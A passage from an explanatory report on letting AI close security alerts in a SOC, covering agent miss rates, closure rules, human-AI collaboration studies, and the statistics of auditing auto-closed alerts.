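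The decline follows from the model's assumptions. The tools detect 98.4% of attacks, the simulated analyst recognises 90% of those, and 0.984 × 0.90 is about 0.885. The simulation counts every unreviewed flagged attack as detected, so review can only reduce the total. It is therefore no evidence that people should stop looking at alerts the AI has cleared. Aljumaily and colleagues also acknowledge that the best amount of human review goes up if automated responses sometimes fail.

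The phishing trial suggests that the loss is real, though. If the AI's precision is 80%, it flags 24 harmless emails along with the 96 attacks. Analysts accepted 54% of the wrong "malicious" verdicts, so they would correctly clear only about 11 of those 24 emails while wrongly clearing 12 attacks. For email, the SOC could instead quarantine everything the AI flags and have analysts check what it clears. Acting automatically is riskier when the response would disconnect a server.

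### How many attacks do AI agents miss?

Tsegai and colleagues ran their tests on ALERT-BENCH, which they built to measure triage under realistic conditions. It replays recorded activity from a simulated company network into a SIEM. An agent receives one alert, chooses which logs to search, and then escalates or dismisses the alert. The main test has 1,247 alerts, of which 225 (18%) relate to attacks.

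The multi-agent system AIDA missed 3.1% of the attack alerts, compared with 40.4% to 70.2% for the five common agent designs. AIDA sent 18.4% of all alerts to analysts, and 99.3% of the alerts it dismissed were harmless. Each alert took about 13 seconds and cost about 11 cents.

The share of dismissals that are correct can make a poor agent look safe. The best of the five simpler agents was right about 92% of the time when it dismissed an alert, yet it missed 40% of attacks. If only 1% of alerts were attacks, an agent with the same miss rate would be right on 99.6% of its dismissals. To know what it loses through automatic closure, a SOC needs the share of attacks missed, which is much harder to measure.

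AIDA's low miss rate comes almost entirely from alerts about web scanning. The system missed all three alerts about service scanning and one of the two about an intruder gaining higher privileges. Five alerts are too few for a reliable estimate, but an intruder with higher privileges can do far more damage than a web scan. On a second simulated network, 20 of the 337 alerts (6%) were attacks, of more varied kinds, and AIDA caught 19 of them.

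A SOC also can't assume that a published miss rate will hold for a different model. AIDA and the five simpler agents ran on GPT-4.1, which dates from April 2025. Much stronger models have come out since, and they may miss fewer attacks. When Tsegai and colleagues ran AIDA on five models with public weights, the F1 score ranged from 0.10 to 0.95, and a model with 9 billion parameters beat one with 120 billion.

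### Closing by confidence or by evidence

Most SOCs that let an AI close alerts will want it to close only some of its "benign" verdicts. The simplest rule uses the AI's own confidence, as in Google's example, where confident verdicts close the alert and less confident ones go to an analyst. The formula for reading time gives the threshold. If a missed attack costs M hours, closing an alert unseen is worthwhile when the probability that it is malicious is below

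t / (c × M).

The threshold for closing an alert without review is just under a 0.5% chance of attack, assuming that a review takes 15 minutes, the reviewer has a 54% chance of noticing the AI's mistake, and each missed attack means a loss of 100 hours. The AI must therefore be able to tell an alert with a 0.3% chance of being an attack from one with a 3% chance. Its probabilities also have to be calibrated, meaning that about 3% of the alerts it rates at 3% are attacks.

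A language model's stated confidence may be far less precise than that. In one of Tsegai and colleagues' examples, the investigating agent was 95% confident that seven ordinary mailbox logins were an attack. The challenging agent's confidence was more informative. It rated its objection at 0.8 or higher in all 31 cases where the judge overturned the first verdict, and at 0.2 or lower in all the others. But those 31 were all false alarms, so the result doesn't show that a challenger can also identify wrong "benign" verdicts.

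A SOC can also decide which alerts the AI may close based on what the AI found. Across the five simpler agents, investigations that retrieved no records led to 937 correct dismissals and 211 missed attacks. About 18% of these dismissed alerts were attacks, the same share as in the whole test, so the searches had not helped the agents distinguish attacks from harmless alerts. An analyst reviewing these alerts would have seen 211 of the 602 missed attacks.

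### Closing by alert type and possible damage

A rule based on alert type lets the AI close routine alerts, such as those from a known vulnerability scanner, and keeps others for analysts. It suits cases where the AI is more accurate on some types than others, because average accuracy can hide the types on which it fails. Possible damage also matters, because a compromised administrator account usually does far more damage than a compromised guest laptop, even if the two alerts are equally likely to be attacks. The more damage a missed attack would do, the lower the probability of an attack must be for the AI to close the alert, so an alert about the administrator account could go to an analyst when an otherwise identical alert about the laptop would not.

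*Automated Alert Classification and Triage (AACT)* (Turcotte, Labrèche and Paquette, 2025) describes a system that learns such distinctions from analysts' decisions. AACT runs at the security company Sophos, whose SOC monitors many customers' networks. For each new alert, it calculates how often analysts opened an investigation into alerts of the same type, or into alerts about the same users and machines, over the past one, seven and 30 days. It does this both for the customer concerned and for all customers together. A classifier turns these rates into a score, and AACT closes alerts that score below a set threshold.

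Over six months, AACT handled about 3.1 million alerts and cut the number shown to analysts by 61%. Turcotte and colleagues report that it wrongly closed 1.36% of the alerts that deserved investigation. These results are much better evidence about live operations than a benchmark can give, but the study measured errors against analysts' decisions. If analysts habitually dismiss a certain kind of attack, AACT learns to dismiss it too, and the error never appears in the figures.

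The threshold for closing alerts determines how much work the AI saves analysts and how many threats it misses. In a test on past Sophos alerts, a cautious threshold removed 34% of the queue and wrongly closed 1.5% of the 161,886 alerts that analysts had investigated, or roughly 2,400. Some of these mistakes would have done no harm, because investigations contained five alerts on average and another alert could have led an analyst to the same incident. On a public set of simulated attacks, a less cautious threshold removed 95% of alerts but missed 9% of the malicious ones.

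### Closing by past agreement with analysts

Swimlane's tiers base autonomy on agreement during shadow mode, with automatic closure from 98% and one-click confirmation at 90%.

When nearly all alerts are benign, an AI can pass the 98% agreement threshold without catching any attacks. Measuring agreement separately on the cases that analysts called malicious would prevent this, but it takes many attacks to tell a good AI from a mediocre one. If 1,000 cases include only ten attacks, an AI that catches 80% of attacks has an 11% chance of catching all ten.

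The rule can also reject an excellent AI if the analysts are unreliable. Without AI, analysts in the phishing trial correctly identified about 82% of attacks and 65% of harmless emails. If 12% of emails were malicious, a perfect AI would agree with them only 67% of the time and would get no autonomy. Agreement is therefore a sound basis for closing alerts automatically only where analysts are accurate and the comparison includes plenty of attacks.

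*Principled Human-AI Collaboration in Agentic Workflows* (2026) treats delegation in general as a statistical problem. The aim is to automate as much as possible while meeting human experts' quality standards, and the paper derives a minimum amount of expert evaluation that this requires. For a SOC, this suggests that analysts should keep handling a type of alert until they have judged enough examples, even if the first results look good.

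### Learning when to defer

The rules so far have fixed thresholds. Learned deferral replaces them with a second model that learns which alerts the first one is likely to get wrong and passes those to a person. Jalalvand, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive alert prioritisation in security operations centres via learning to defer*, built such a system for SOC alerts. It works in four steps:

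1. A group of four classifiers assigns the alert one of five severity levels, from "normal" to "critical".
2. The system looks for a matching alert that an analyst has already checked. If it finds one, it uses the analyst's severity level.
3. For any other alert, a deferral agent either accepts the classifiers' answer or sends the alert to an analyst.
4. The analyst confirms or corrects the severity. The agent receives a reward or penalty that depends on whether deferring was the right choice, and adjusts its future decisions.

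Jalalvand and colleagues compared this system with a fixed rule that sent an alert to an analyst when fewer than three of the four classifiers agreed. They used two public collections of network attacks and simulated 12 weeks of work at about 400 alerts an hour. Accuracy on critical alerts was 13 to 16% higher than with the comparison methods on one collection and 60 to 67% higher on the other. On the first collection, the system also sent 37% fewer alerts to analysts.

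The simulation used correct labels from the data in place of feedback from real analysts. The simulated analyst was therefore never wrong, although it had only 48 minutes an hour for reviews. Real analysts make mistakes, and the second step could multiply them. If an analyst wrongly marks an attack as "normal", the system gives the same label to every later alert that matches. Jalalvand and colleagues showed that a deferral agent can learn from perfect feedback, but they did not test it with feedback from tired people who may themselves be following the AI.

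### Is it better to divide decisions than to share them?

Under all these rules, the AI decides some cases and people decide others. The usual alternative is for the AI to advise on each case and a person to make the final decision. Research outside security suggests that this arrangement often leads to worse decisions than the better of the two would make alone.

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. Differences are given in Hedges' g, roughly the number of standard deviations between two averages. People with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64), but worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI (g = −0.23).

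People and AI together did better than either alone when people were better than the AI at the task (g = 0.46), but worse than the AI alone when the AI was better (g = −0.54). In one set of experiments, an AI identified fake hotel reviews with 73% accuracy, people with 55%, and the two together with 69%. On bird photographs, the AI scored 73%, people 81%, and the combination 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI.

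The results of the phishing trial resemble those for the hotel reviews. By design, the agent's verdicts were right on 23 of the 25 emails in each queue, or 92%. The published rates imply an accuracy of about 83% for analysts who saw those verdicts and 68% for analysts without AI. But accuracy counts a missed attack and a false alarm equally, and the analysts caught about as many attacks as the agent did.

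Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) have since repeated the exercise for generative AI in *AutoAnalysis*, using AI agents to collect 1,955 results from 420 papers. Humans and AI together again did worse than the better of the two alone (g = −0.35), although only 171 of the results allowed that comparison.

One possible reason is that people count the same evidence twice. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) models people who treat an AI's advice as independent of what they already know, even when both come from the same information. Once the AI is good enough, it does better alone than with such a person. If their information overlaps heavily, this happens as soon as the AI is better than the person. Someone who combined the two sources perfectly would always add something to the AI's judgment. When an analyst and an AI read the same logs, their information overlaps heavily,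 so analysts add most when they know something the logs don't contain, such as that a colleague is travelling.

Direct evidence that dividing the work is better is limited. Only three of the 106 experiments in the 2024 analysis assigned people and AI separate parts of a task in advance. Their average result was positive (g = 0.22), but the uncertainty range was −0.42 to 0.87. In the 2026 analysis, some division of labour was associated with better results, but the experiments that divided the work may also have differed in other ways.

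### An experiment that divided cases by confidence

*Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2026) tested dividing cases between people and AI on a fact-checking task. In the first stage, 1,501 people judged whether statements drawn from Wikipedia were true. They were given a link to a Google search and GPT-4o's estimate of the probability that the statement was true. When the AI was confident, people would have done better to follow it. When it put the probability at 50%, people were right 62% of the time.

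The best policy therefore let the AI decide when its estimate was below 33% or above 69%, and gave the remaining statements to people. The researchers predicted the accuracy of several policies from the first stage:

| Policy | Predicted accuracy |
|---|---|
| People decide everything without AI | 67.3% |
| People decide everything with the AI's estimate | 73.5% |
| AI decides confident cases, people decide the rest without its estimate | 74.8% |
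| AI decides confident cases, people decide the rest with its estimate | 75.1% |

A second experiment with new participants confirmed these predictions to within 1.6 percentage points. Once the AI had handled the cases it was confident about, showing people its estimate for the rest improved accuracy very little. If that held in a SOC, analysts could judge the alerts passed to them without seeing the AI's verdict, and the team would avoid much of the overreliance with little loss of accuracy.

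Two differences from security work make this uncertain. The experiment counted both kinds of error equally, while a SOC would need much more confidence to close an alert than to escalate it. Agarwal and colleagues also calibrated the AI's estimates on about 42,000 statements with known answers, about a third of them false. A SOC rarely has thousands of confirmed attacks to calibrate with.

Human judgment also adds less as the AI improves. Agarwal and colleagues estimated what would happen if GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading model of mid-2026, replaced GPT-4o. The best policy still sent some statements to people, but far fewer, and was only negligibly more accurate than letting the AI decide everything. A SOC therefore needs new measurements to set its rules for dividing the work whenever it changes its AI.

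### When the AI gives no verdict

When an AI passes an uncertain alert to an analyst, it can also withhold its verdict, which researchers call abstention. The analyst then has no verdict to over-rely on for that alert, but abstention may change how analysts treat the verdicts the AI does give.

In *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues, 2026), 455 people made eight personal finance decisions. They chose an option, saw the AI's advice, and could then change their answer. For about half the participants, the AI gave no advice on two of the first six decisions. The researchers measured how often people switched to the AI's recommendation on the last two, where everyone received advice.

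Among the 115 people who rated their own financial expertise highest, the acceptance rate for the AI's advice was 53.3% when the AI had sometimes abstained and 38.2% when it always advised. Among the others, the rates were 68.1% and 73.4%, a difference that could be due to chance. The confident group may have found it less tiring to weigh the advice against their own view when the AI gave it less often.

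Experienced analysts might therefore follow an AI more readily if it gives no verdict on some alerts. This would help where they now reject correct verdicts, but it could also make them accept more wrong ones. The experiment can't measure that risk because the AI's advice was always correct. Wolczynski and colleagues also chose the abstentions at random, while a SOC's AI would withhold its verdict on the hardest alerts. Analysts might then take any "benign" verdict it does give as a sign that the alert is safe.

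## How many auto-closed alerts must be checked, and what do the checks show?

A SOC that rechecks a random 5% of its auto-closed alerts can estimate how often the AI closes a real attack, but it will find only about one in 20 of those attacks. In a SOC with 2,700 closures a day, a month of such checks could find nothing even if the AI were missing two attacks a day. Several security companies describe such audits, but none of their accounts gives the number of missed attacks found.

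### From a sample to an error rate

In an audit, software picks auto-closed alerts at random and an analyst reinvestigates each one. The selection must be random so that the SOC can apply the result to the alerts nobody rechecks. An analyst who picks odd-looking alerts may well find more attacks, but can't estimate from them how many remain among the other alerts.

If reviewers check n closures and find x attacks, the best estimate of the share of closures that were real attacks is x/n. This share is m in the formula for reading time per extra attack, and it is different from the share of attacks that the AI misses.

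A sample with no attacks gives an estimate of zero, which is usually too optimistic. It is more useful to ask how high the error rate could be and still leave a reasonable chance of a clean sample. If a share p of closures hide attacks, the chance that n random checks find none is (1 − p)^n. Setting that chance to 5% gives

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n,

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. After 300 clean checks, for example, the 95% upper limit is 1%. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended this rule to surgeons who report a series of operations without complications. It works for samples of more than 30.

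### An audit of 2,700 closures a day

Large organisations receive more than 3,000 alerts a day, according to Fuchs (2026). If the AI closes 2,700 of them and the SOC rechecks 5%, analysts must check 135 a day. At 15 minutes each, the checks take about 34 hours, which is a day's work for more than four analysts.

If one closure in 10,000 hides an attack, the AI closes an alert for a real attack about every four days. The audit, which checks 135 closures a day, finds one about every 74 days (10,000 / 135), so it finds none in about two months out of three.

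If the SOC checks 4,050 closed alerts in a month and finds no missed attacks, the upper limit on the error rate is 3/4,050, or one in 1,350. At 2,700 closures a day, that means up to two missed attacks a day, or 60 over the month. The true monthly number in this example is about eight.

Auditing for longer lowers the upper limit on the error rate but not on the number of missed attacks. If a SOC checks 5% of its closures for a year and finds no missed attacks, the limit on the error rate is about one in 16,000, but up to 60 attacks could still have been missed that year. If it checks a share f of its closures and finds none, the limit on the number missed is about 3/f, however long the period. Checking 10% instead of 5% would halve that limit to 30.

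The audit is also a poor way to stop attacks, since each wrongly closed alert has only a 5% chance of being sampled. If an attack sets off five alerts and the AI wrongly closes them all, the chance that at least one is sampled rises to 23%. But a reviewer would reach that alert hours or days later, often too late to stop the attack. An audit therefore measures the quality of the AI's closures and can't replace a second check on each alert.

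### What a SOC can learn when the audit finds little

A daily audit will quickly expose a large rise in the AI's error rate. Suppose an update raises the rate from one in 10,000 closures to one in 1,000. Reviewers would then find an attack about once a week, and the chance of finding none in a month would fall from 67% to under 2%. If the error rate only doubled, the change could go unnoticed for many months, because the expected number of attacks found per month would rise only from 0.4 to 0.8.

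A clean audit can also help a SOC decide whether to let the AI close alerts unseen. That decision depends on how many hours analysts would need to find each missed attack if they read everything. When n checks of length t find nothing, the answer is, with 95% confidence, at least

n × t / 3,

which is a third of the time the audit took. The clean month took about 1,010 hours, so reading everything would cost at least 340 hours per attack found. This holds even if reviewers overlook some attacks, provided that analysts reading the full queue would overlook just as many. If a missed attack costs the SOC less than 340 hours of work, it can defend automatic closure on this evidence. If some missed attacks would cost far more, a clean month doesn't settle the question.

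Audits are much more informative when the AI often misses attacks. In the example of 1,000 reported emails, an AI that caught 80% of attacks cleared 904 emails, of which 24, or one in 38, were attacks. A 5% sample of those closures would be 45 emails and would contain more than one attack on average. The SOC would know within days that this AI's closures need review.

### Why factory sampling tables fit rare attacks poorly

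Several security companies take their sample sizes from acceptance sampling, a method from manufacturing in which an inspector checks a random sample from a batch and accepts or rejects the whole batch according to the number of defects in the sample. ISO's *Sampling procedures for inspection by attributes* (2026), the current edition of ISO 2859-1, organises its tables by the acceptance quality limit (AQL), the highest average percentage of defective items a buyer considers acceptable. The user looks up the batch size to find how many items to check and how many of them may be defective. The standard covers records and administrative procedures as well as manufactured goods.

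The managed security company Expel used these tables to check its analysts' work before AI agents did much triage. *How to measure SOC quality* (Peters and Hencinski, 2021) describes a daily check of 20 out of about 500 alerts. Inspectors recorded on a check sheet whether the analyst had followed the right process. They found that analysts investigated alerts from Amazon's cloud in different ways and made mistakes when typing up reports of common incidents, and Expel automated both tasks.

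MalcomVetter's *Introducing AQL (Acceptable Quality Limits) for Cybersecurity* applies the method to automated verdicts at the security company Wirespeed. Expel's account is earlier, although MalcomVetter believes that nobody had used the method in cybersecurity before. A missed attack is a critical defect, a false alarm or wrong category is major, and a cosmetic mistake is minor. For a batch of 1,201 to 3,200 items, the table in Wirespeed's *Acceptable Quality Limits* prescribes a sample of 125. The batch passes if the sample contains no critical defects, at most seven major defects and at most ten minor ones.

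This works well for common defects. If 10% of investigations have the wrong category, the batch will fail more than 90% of the time. For missed attacks, the same 125 checks are much less reliable:

| Missed attacks in a batch of 2,700 closures | Chance that the batch passes |
|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 10 | 62% |
| 27 | 28% |
| 65 | 4% |

A rule of "zero critical defects" requires only that a sample of 125 contain none, so a batch with ten missed attacks will usually pass. When a batch fails, MalcomVetter recommends inspecting all of it by hand. For 2,700 alerts at 15 minutes each, that takes 675 hours, which is one reason to follow the accompanying advice to start with small batches.

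The tables were not designed for defects this rare. The US Department of Defense's *Sampling Procedures and Tables for Inspection by Attributes* (1989), an older standard of the same type, restricts its plans to quality limits of 0.01% or higher and describes them as unsuitable for defects counted in parts per million. One missed attack in 10,000 closures is 0.01%, the bottom of that range, so a SOC with a lower miss rate would fall outside it. The standard requires at least 125 checks for a limit of 0.10%. If the number of checks rises in proportion, a limit of 0.01% would require 1,250, nearly half of the day's closures.

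The rules for adjusting the amount of inspection have the same weakness. Under the American standard, inspectors tighten their checks after rejecting two out of five or fewer consecutive batches, and may relax them after accepting at least ten in a row, if some other conditions are met. In this example, an AI that wrongly closes one alert in 1,000 misses nearly three attacks a day but still has a 29% chance of ten clean batches in a row, so a SOC could relax its checks despite the missed attacks.

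ISO also intends its method for a continuing series of batches from one producer using one process. A SOC's process changes whenever someone updates the AI or adds a detection rule, and attackers change their methods too. Clean checks from before an update are weak evidence about closures after it, so a SOC should restart its count after each update.

### Checking more where attacks are likelier

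A SOC can find more missed attacks with the same number of checks if it divides its closures into groups (strata) and samples the riskier groups more heavily. Closures after an empty or failed search are an obvious group to sample more, since simple agents in the tests by Tsegai and colleagues dismissed many attacks after finding no records. According to D3 Security's *100 Wrong Verdicts a Day*, a vendor's argument for its own product, this can happen when the surrounding software doesn't record that a search failed, so the language model receives the same empty result as it would from a clean machine.

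Suppose that 200 of the 2,700 daily closures followed an empty or failed search, and that these 200 include half of the missed attacks. If the SOC still checked 135 closures a day but drew 100 of them from this group and 35 from the other 2,500, it would find a missed attack about every two weeks instead of every 74 days.

The gain comes at the expense of knowledge about the other group. A clean month would include only 1,050 checks there, so the upper limit on missed attacks among ordinary closures would rise from two a day to seven. The SOC also has to weight its finds when it estimates the total:

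estimated missed attacks = sum over all groups of (closures in the group) × (attacks found) / (closures checked).

Reviewers checked half of the risky group, so each attack found there counts as two in the estimate. An attack found among the ordinary closures counts as about 71, so even one would change the estimate greatly.

Setting the sample for low-risk alerts to zero would be a mistake. *Ignored low-priority alerts fuel real enterprise breaches* (Williams, 2026) reports that the security company Intezer analysed more than 25 million alerts and found that nearly 1% of confirmed incidents began with an alert that a detection tool had labelled low-severity or informational. Intezer estimates that this amounts to about 50 real threats per organisation per year. The labels came from detection tools, not an AI investigator, and Intezer sells a product that investigates such alerts. Even so,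 if about 99% of incidents began with higher-severity alerts, a SOC has good reason to sample those more heavily and some reason to keep checking low-severity ones.

### Seeding attacks with known answers

A SOC can avoid the long wait for rare misses by staging attacks for the AI to find. Each staged attack is a seeded case, meaning a test with a known answer placed in the normal work queue. For example, a tester signs in to a company account from a rented server abroad and sets up a rule that forwards the account's email. The SOC then records whether the AI escalates or closes the resulting alert. Someone must know which alerts are tests, so that analysts don't disconnect a real machine because of one.

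Seeding measures recall directly, because the SOC knows how many attacks there were. If the AI catches 90 of 100 seeded attacks, its recall on attacks like these is probably between 83% and 95%. The SOC can then estimate how many real attacks the AI misses. If a share r of attacks is caught and analysts confirm A attacks among the alerts that the AI flagged, the number missed is about

A × (1 − r) / r.

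With 40 confirmed attacks in a month, that gives about four missed attacks, with a range of roughly two to eight because r is uncertain. If a month of random checks found no missed attacks, the same SOC could conclude only that the AI had missed between 0 and 60, which means its recall was between 40% and 100%.

The narrower range is valid only if the seeded attacks are about as hard to detect as the real ones. Testers tend to reproduce attacks they know, which may be the ones the AI handles best. One common type can also dominate the result, as web scans did in the main test of AIDA. And if every test uses the same few accounts, an AI that learns from past cases may come to recognise the accounts and not the attack. Random checks of real closures are slow, but they can turn up a kind of attack that nobody thought to seed, so each method makes up for a weakness in the other. (A SOC can also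 seed wrong AI verdicts to test its analysts, which is a separate exercise.)

### The elusion test in legal document review

Lawyers face a similar problem when they search for evidence. A party to a lawsuit may have to hand over every relevant document from a collection of millions. Software ranks the documents by how relevant they seem, and people read from the top of the ranking and stop at some point. In an elusion test, reviewers then read a random sample of the unread documents to estimate how many relevant ones remain, which is the same calculation as in an audit of auto-closed alerts.

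In a dispute between Deal Genius and O2COOL, described in a ruling on FindLaw, one side sampled 2,397 of 590,706 leftover documents and found two relevant ones. That suggests about 490 relevant documents in the full set, but because the sample contained only two, the 95% range is about 60 to 1,780.

The test can also make the whole review look better than it was. ACEDS's *The Elusion Illusion and the AI Revolution*, by Douglas Forrest, who advises plaintiffs' lawyers, gives a hypothetical example in which people read one million of five million documents and mark 250,000 as relevant. A sample of the four million unread documents suggests that 80,000 relevant ones remain, so recall appears to be 250,000 / 330,000, or 76%. But samples of the documents they read show that they wrongly marked 25,000 as relevant and wrongly rejected 300,000, so the true recall is 225,000 / 605,000, or 37%.

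Real reviews have shown similar gaps. In a 2024 comparison that Forrest cites, elusion tests overstated recall by 16 to 36 percentage points in five instances. In June 2026 the law firm Redgrave published a study of 45,004 documents from a public archive on opioid marketing. According to Cameron's *Gen AI TAR*, a team of 24 reviewers working with ranking software appeared to have found 100% of the relevant documents, judging by a sample of the unread ones, but a random sample of the entire collection put the figure at 64%. Nearly all the missed documents were ones that a person had read and wrongly rejected. Judges in two large American cases, following a model from poultry litigation in the late 2010s, ordered samples of the rejected and accepted documents as well as the unread ones.

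A SOC can also lose attacks when the AI flags an alert and an analyst wrongly clears it. In the example of 1,000 emails, the AI missed 24 attacks and analysts cleared another 12 that it had flagged, leaving 84 caught. If the SOC audited only the auto-closed emails, it would estimate recall at 84 / 108, or 78%, when it had caught 84 / 120, or 70%. To measure the whole process, the SOC also has to sample the alerts its analysts closed.

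Legal reviewers have an easier task in one respect, because relevant documents are much more common than attacks. According to a second article from ACEDS, estimating recall from random samples becomes increasingly burdensome when very few documents are relevant. In the hypothetical example, 2% of the unread documents were relevant. If one in 10,000 closures were an attack, a SOC would need 200 times as many checks to find as many attacks as the reviewers found relevant documents.

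### What security companies say they check

Most published accounts come from companies that sell the services they describe. Tevet (2025) describes Intezer's programme in *Quality Assurance in Intezer's Autonomous SOC*, and Bortoluzzi (2026) describes the programme at the Swiss security company InfoGuard in *AI Analyses in the SOC*. Dropzone AI and the consultancy PwC have also published accounts, and *AI Decision Review Guidelines* is a public template for SOCs.

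| Account | What gets checked | What counts as an error |
|---|---|---|
| Tevet (Intezer) | A random 5% of all alerts, plus customers' ratings of verdicts | A wrong verdict in either direction |
| Dropzone AI | Periodic samples of AI investigations | An attack not escalated, or a harmless alert escalated |
| MalcomVetter (Wirespeed) | A random sample from each batch of automated verdicts | A missed attack, a false alarm, a wrong category or a cosmetic mistake |
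| Bortoluzzi (InfoGuard) | Weekly random samples, with a higher share of critical cases | Anything from a missed serious incident to a procedural slip, in three classes |
| PwC | Every ticket, reviewed by an AI agent | A departure from the client's procedures or from industry frameworks |
| *AI Decision Review Guidelines* | Daily random spot checks and weekly reviews by theme | An AI decision that the reviewer marks as incorrect |

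The guidelines single out auto-closed alerts for sampling and include an "Auto-Closed Alert Reversal Rate" among the figures to track, but they don't set a sample size. Dropzone AI doesn't give one either, though it says it bases its sampling on ISO 2859-1 and prioritizes recall over precision.

Tevet reports 95% confidence with a margin of error below 2%, which a sample of about 2,400 alerts can provide. That is a reasonable standard for overall accuracy, but it is of little use for estimating missed attacks, because a margin of two percentage points is 200 times an error rate of one in 10,000. Tevet also reports that Intezer's AI sent 3.81% of alerts back to customers in 2024, but does not say how many of the others later proved to be attacks.

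InfoGuard's programme is the most detailed of these and is already running in its SOC. Software selects cases at random each week, reviewers work through a mandatory checklist, and a dashboard shows the share of cases rejected. Each case is classed by its most serious error, so formal mistakes can't obscure a missed attack. Bortoluzzi publishes no results from the dashboard. The account mainly concerns incidents where the AI writes a first analysis for an analyst, so any results might not apply to alerts that nobody sees.

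PwC says that SOCs usually review about 10% of tickets, while its agent scores all of them. People then confirm or correct what the agent flags, which PwC says takes about an hour of hands-on work a week. Reviewing every ticket makes it easier to tell one analyst's lapse from a problem throughout the SOC, such as a phishing procedure that analysts apply inconsistently in nearly a third of cases. But an analyst can follow every procedure and still dismiss a real attack, so the scores don't show how many attacks the SOC missed.

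An AI reviewer could also look for missed attacks. Even if it flagged only one in five of the attacks that the first AI had closed, it would find four times as many as people could in a 5% sample. If it also wrongly flagged 2% of harmless closures, people would have 54 extra alerts to check each day, fewer than the 135 in the random audit. But a second model tends to share the first one's mistakes, so a SOC would still need people to do some random checks to find out what both models miss.

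### How an audit can go wrong

Reviewers may be influenced by the AI they are checking. In Bono's phishing trial, analysts caught 83% of the planted misses when they saw no AI verdict and 54% when they saw one. The form in the guidelines records the AI's decision and confidence next to the reviewer's assessment, and the instructions include no step for judging the alert before seeing the AI's decision.

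If reviewers notice only 54% of the attacks in the sample, as analysts who saw the verdicts did in that trial, a clean month is compatible with 3.7 missed attacks a day instead of two. Hiding the verdict helps only partly, because reviewers know that the AI judged every alert in the sample benign. Forrest lists this knowledge among the causes of bias in legal audits. A SOC can counter this bias by mixing in alerts that the AI escalated and a few seeded attacks. It could also use the seeded attacks to measure what share of attacks its reviewers notice.

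The correct answer may also be uncertain. In the Redgrave study, one expert read 1,000 documents without seeing the AI's verdicts and marked 73 as relevant. The researchers then showed the expert the AI's reasoning on documents the expert had marked irrelevant, and the expert changed ten of those answers. As Cameron points out, either the expert had originally missed about 12% of the relevant documents, or the AI's reasoning had led the expert into some mistakes. The study had no second expert to determine which was true.

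Security reviewers often have even less evidence. If the SOC never collected the relevant logs, another look at the alert won't reveal the attack. Reviewers should record such cases as undecided, since counting them as clean would make the upper limit too low. A SOC could also recheck part of its sample a few weeks later, when other alerts may have exposed an intruder.

If reviewers mistake just 1% of harmless closures for attacks, 135 checks a day would produce about 100 false finds for each real one. The reversal rate would then mostly measure reviewers' mistakes, and someone would have to investigate every reversal before using it to judge or retrain the AI.

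An audit only helps if the SOC acts on what it finds. One confirmed miss in a 5% sample suggests roughly 20 in all, so the SOC should reopen that alert and search its other closures for the same pattern. It also helps to decide in advance when the AI must stop closing a type of alert. Similarly, the American military standard stops sampling once inspectors have rejected five batches under tightened inspection, and sampling doesn't resume until the supplier has corrected the problem. InfoGuard feeds each error back into its guidelines, training, knowledge base or technical settings, but Bortoluzzi doesn't report whether errors became less common as a result.

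### Does auditing change how analysts use the AI?

An audit can lower the AI's error rate if the team fixes the problems found. Any effect on overreliance would be indirect, because the audit covers auto-closed alerts, and analysts accept or reject the AI's verdicts on other alerts. None of the published programmes measured whether analysts accepted fewer wrong verdicts after an audit began. Bortoluzzi presents sampling as a remedy for automation bias, arguing that trust should rest on measurement, but offers no evidence that the measurements change analysts' behaviour.

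Bono's trial gives some reason for doubt. Analysts who saw the agent's verdicts had also been told its error rates, the kind of figures an audit provides, and many still accepted the planted miss. The figures may have helped somewhat, but the trial can't show whether they did because no group saw the verdicts without them.

Analysts might find it more useful to know the specific mistakes that audits find than an overall rate. The radiologists studied by Sossavi and colleagues had all read a summary of the AI's common mistakes, so the study can't show how much the summary helped. A SOC could test this by giving only some of its analysts a list of the mistakes its audits had found.

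Auditing could also increase overreliance. If analysts hear month after month that the audit found nothing, they may conclude that the AI doesn't make mistakes, even though a month with no finds is compatible with 60 missed attacks. A SOC that shares its audit results with analysts should therefore report the upper limit on missed attacks as well as the number found.

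## What does an analyst's rate of agreement with the AI reveal?

The agreement rate is the share of an analyst's decisions that match the AI's verdict, and on its own it can't identify overreliance. Suppose an AI is right on 950 of 1,000 alerts, and two analysts each override 50 of its verdicts, so both have an agreement rate of 95%. One picks the 50 at random. Nearly all of those verdicts were correct, so this analyst is right on only 90.5% of alerts, less often than someone who accepted all 1,000 verdicts without reading the alerts. The other overrides exactly the 50 wrong verdicts and is right every time.

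### What the rate can show

A SOC that already compares verdicts to decide which alerts the AI may close can calculate each analyst's agreement rate at almost no extra cost. The rate is

agreement = a × R + (1 − a) × W,

where a is the share of the AI's verdicts that are right, R is the share of right verdicts that the analyst accepts, and W is the share of wrong verdicts that the analyst accepts. A manager worried about overreliance wants to know W, which has little influence on the total. If the AI is right 95% of the time, catching every one of its errors instead of none lowers an analyst's agreement rate by five points. Rejecting one correct verdict in 19 lowers it by just as much.

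An analyst who agrees with the AI more often than the AI is right must have accepted some wrong verdicts. If the AI is wrong on 5% of alerts and the analyst overrides only 2%, the analyst must have accepted at least three-fifths of the wrong verdicts. To make this inference, the SOC has to know the AI's error rate on the alerts that this analyst handled.

People can also agree with an AI without relying on it. The published rates from Bono's phishing trial imply that analysts who saw the agent's verdicts agreed with it on 83% of emails. Analysts in the control arm, who never saw the verdicts, reached the same verdict as the agent on 65%. Most of the agreement in the first group would therefore probably have occurred without seeing the agent's verdicts.

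### Measures that take the right answer into account

The simplest improvement is to calculate agreement separately for right and wrong AI verdicts, which gives R and W directly. Other measures use the verdict an analyst recorded before seeing the AI's. One is the switch fraction, which Raees and Papangelis define as the share of initial disagreements in which the person changes to the AI's answer. It measures how much influence the AI has, but not whether that influence helped.

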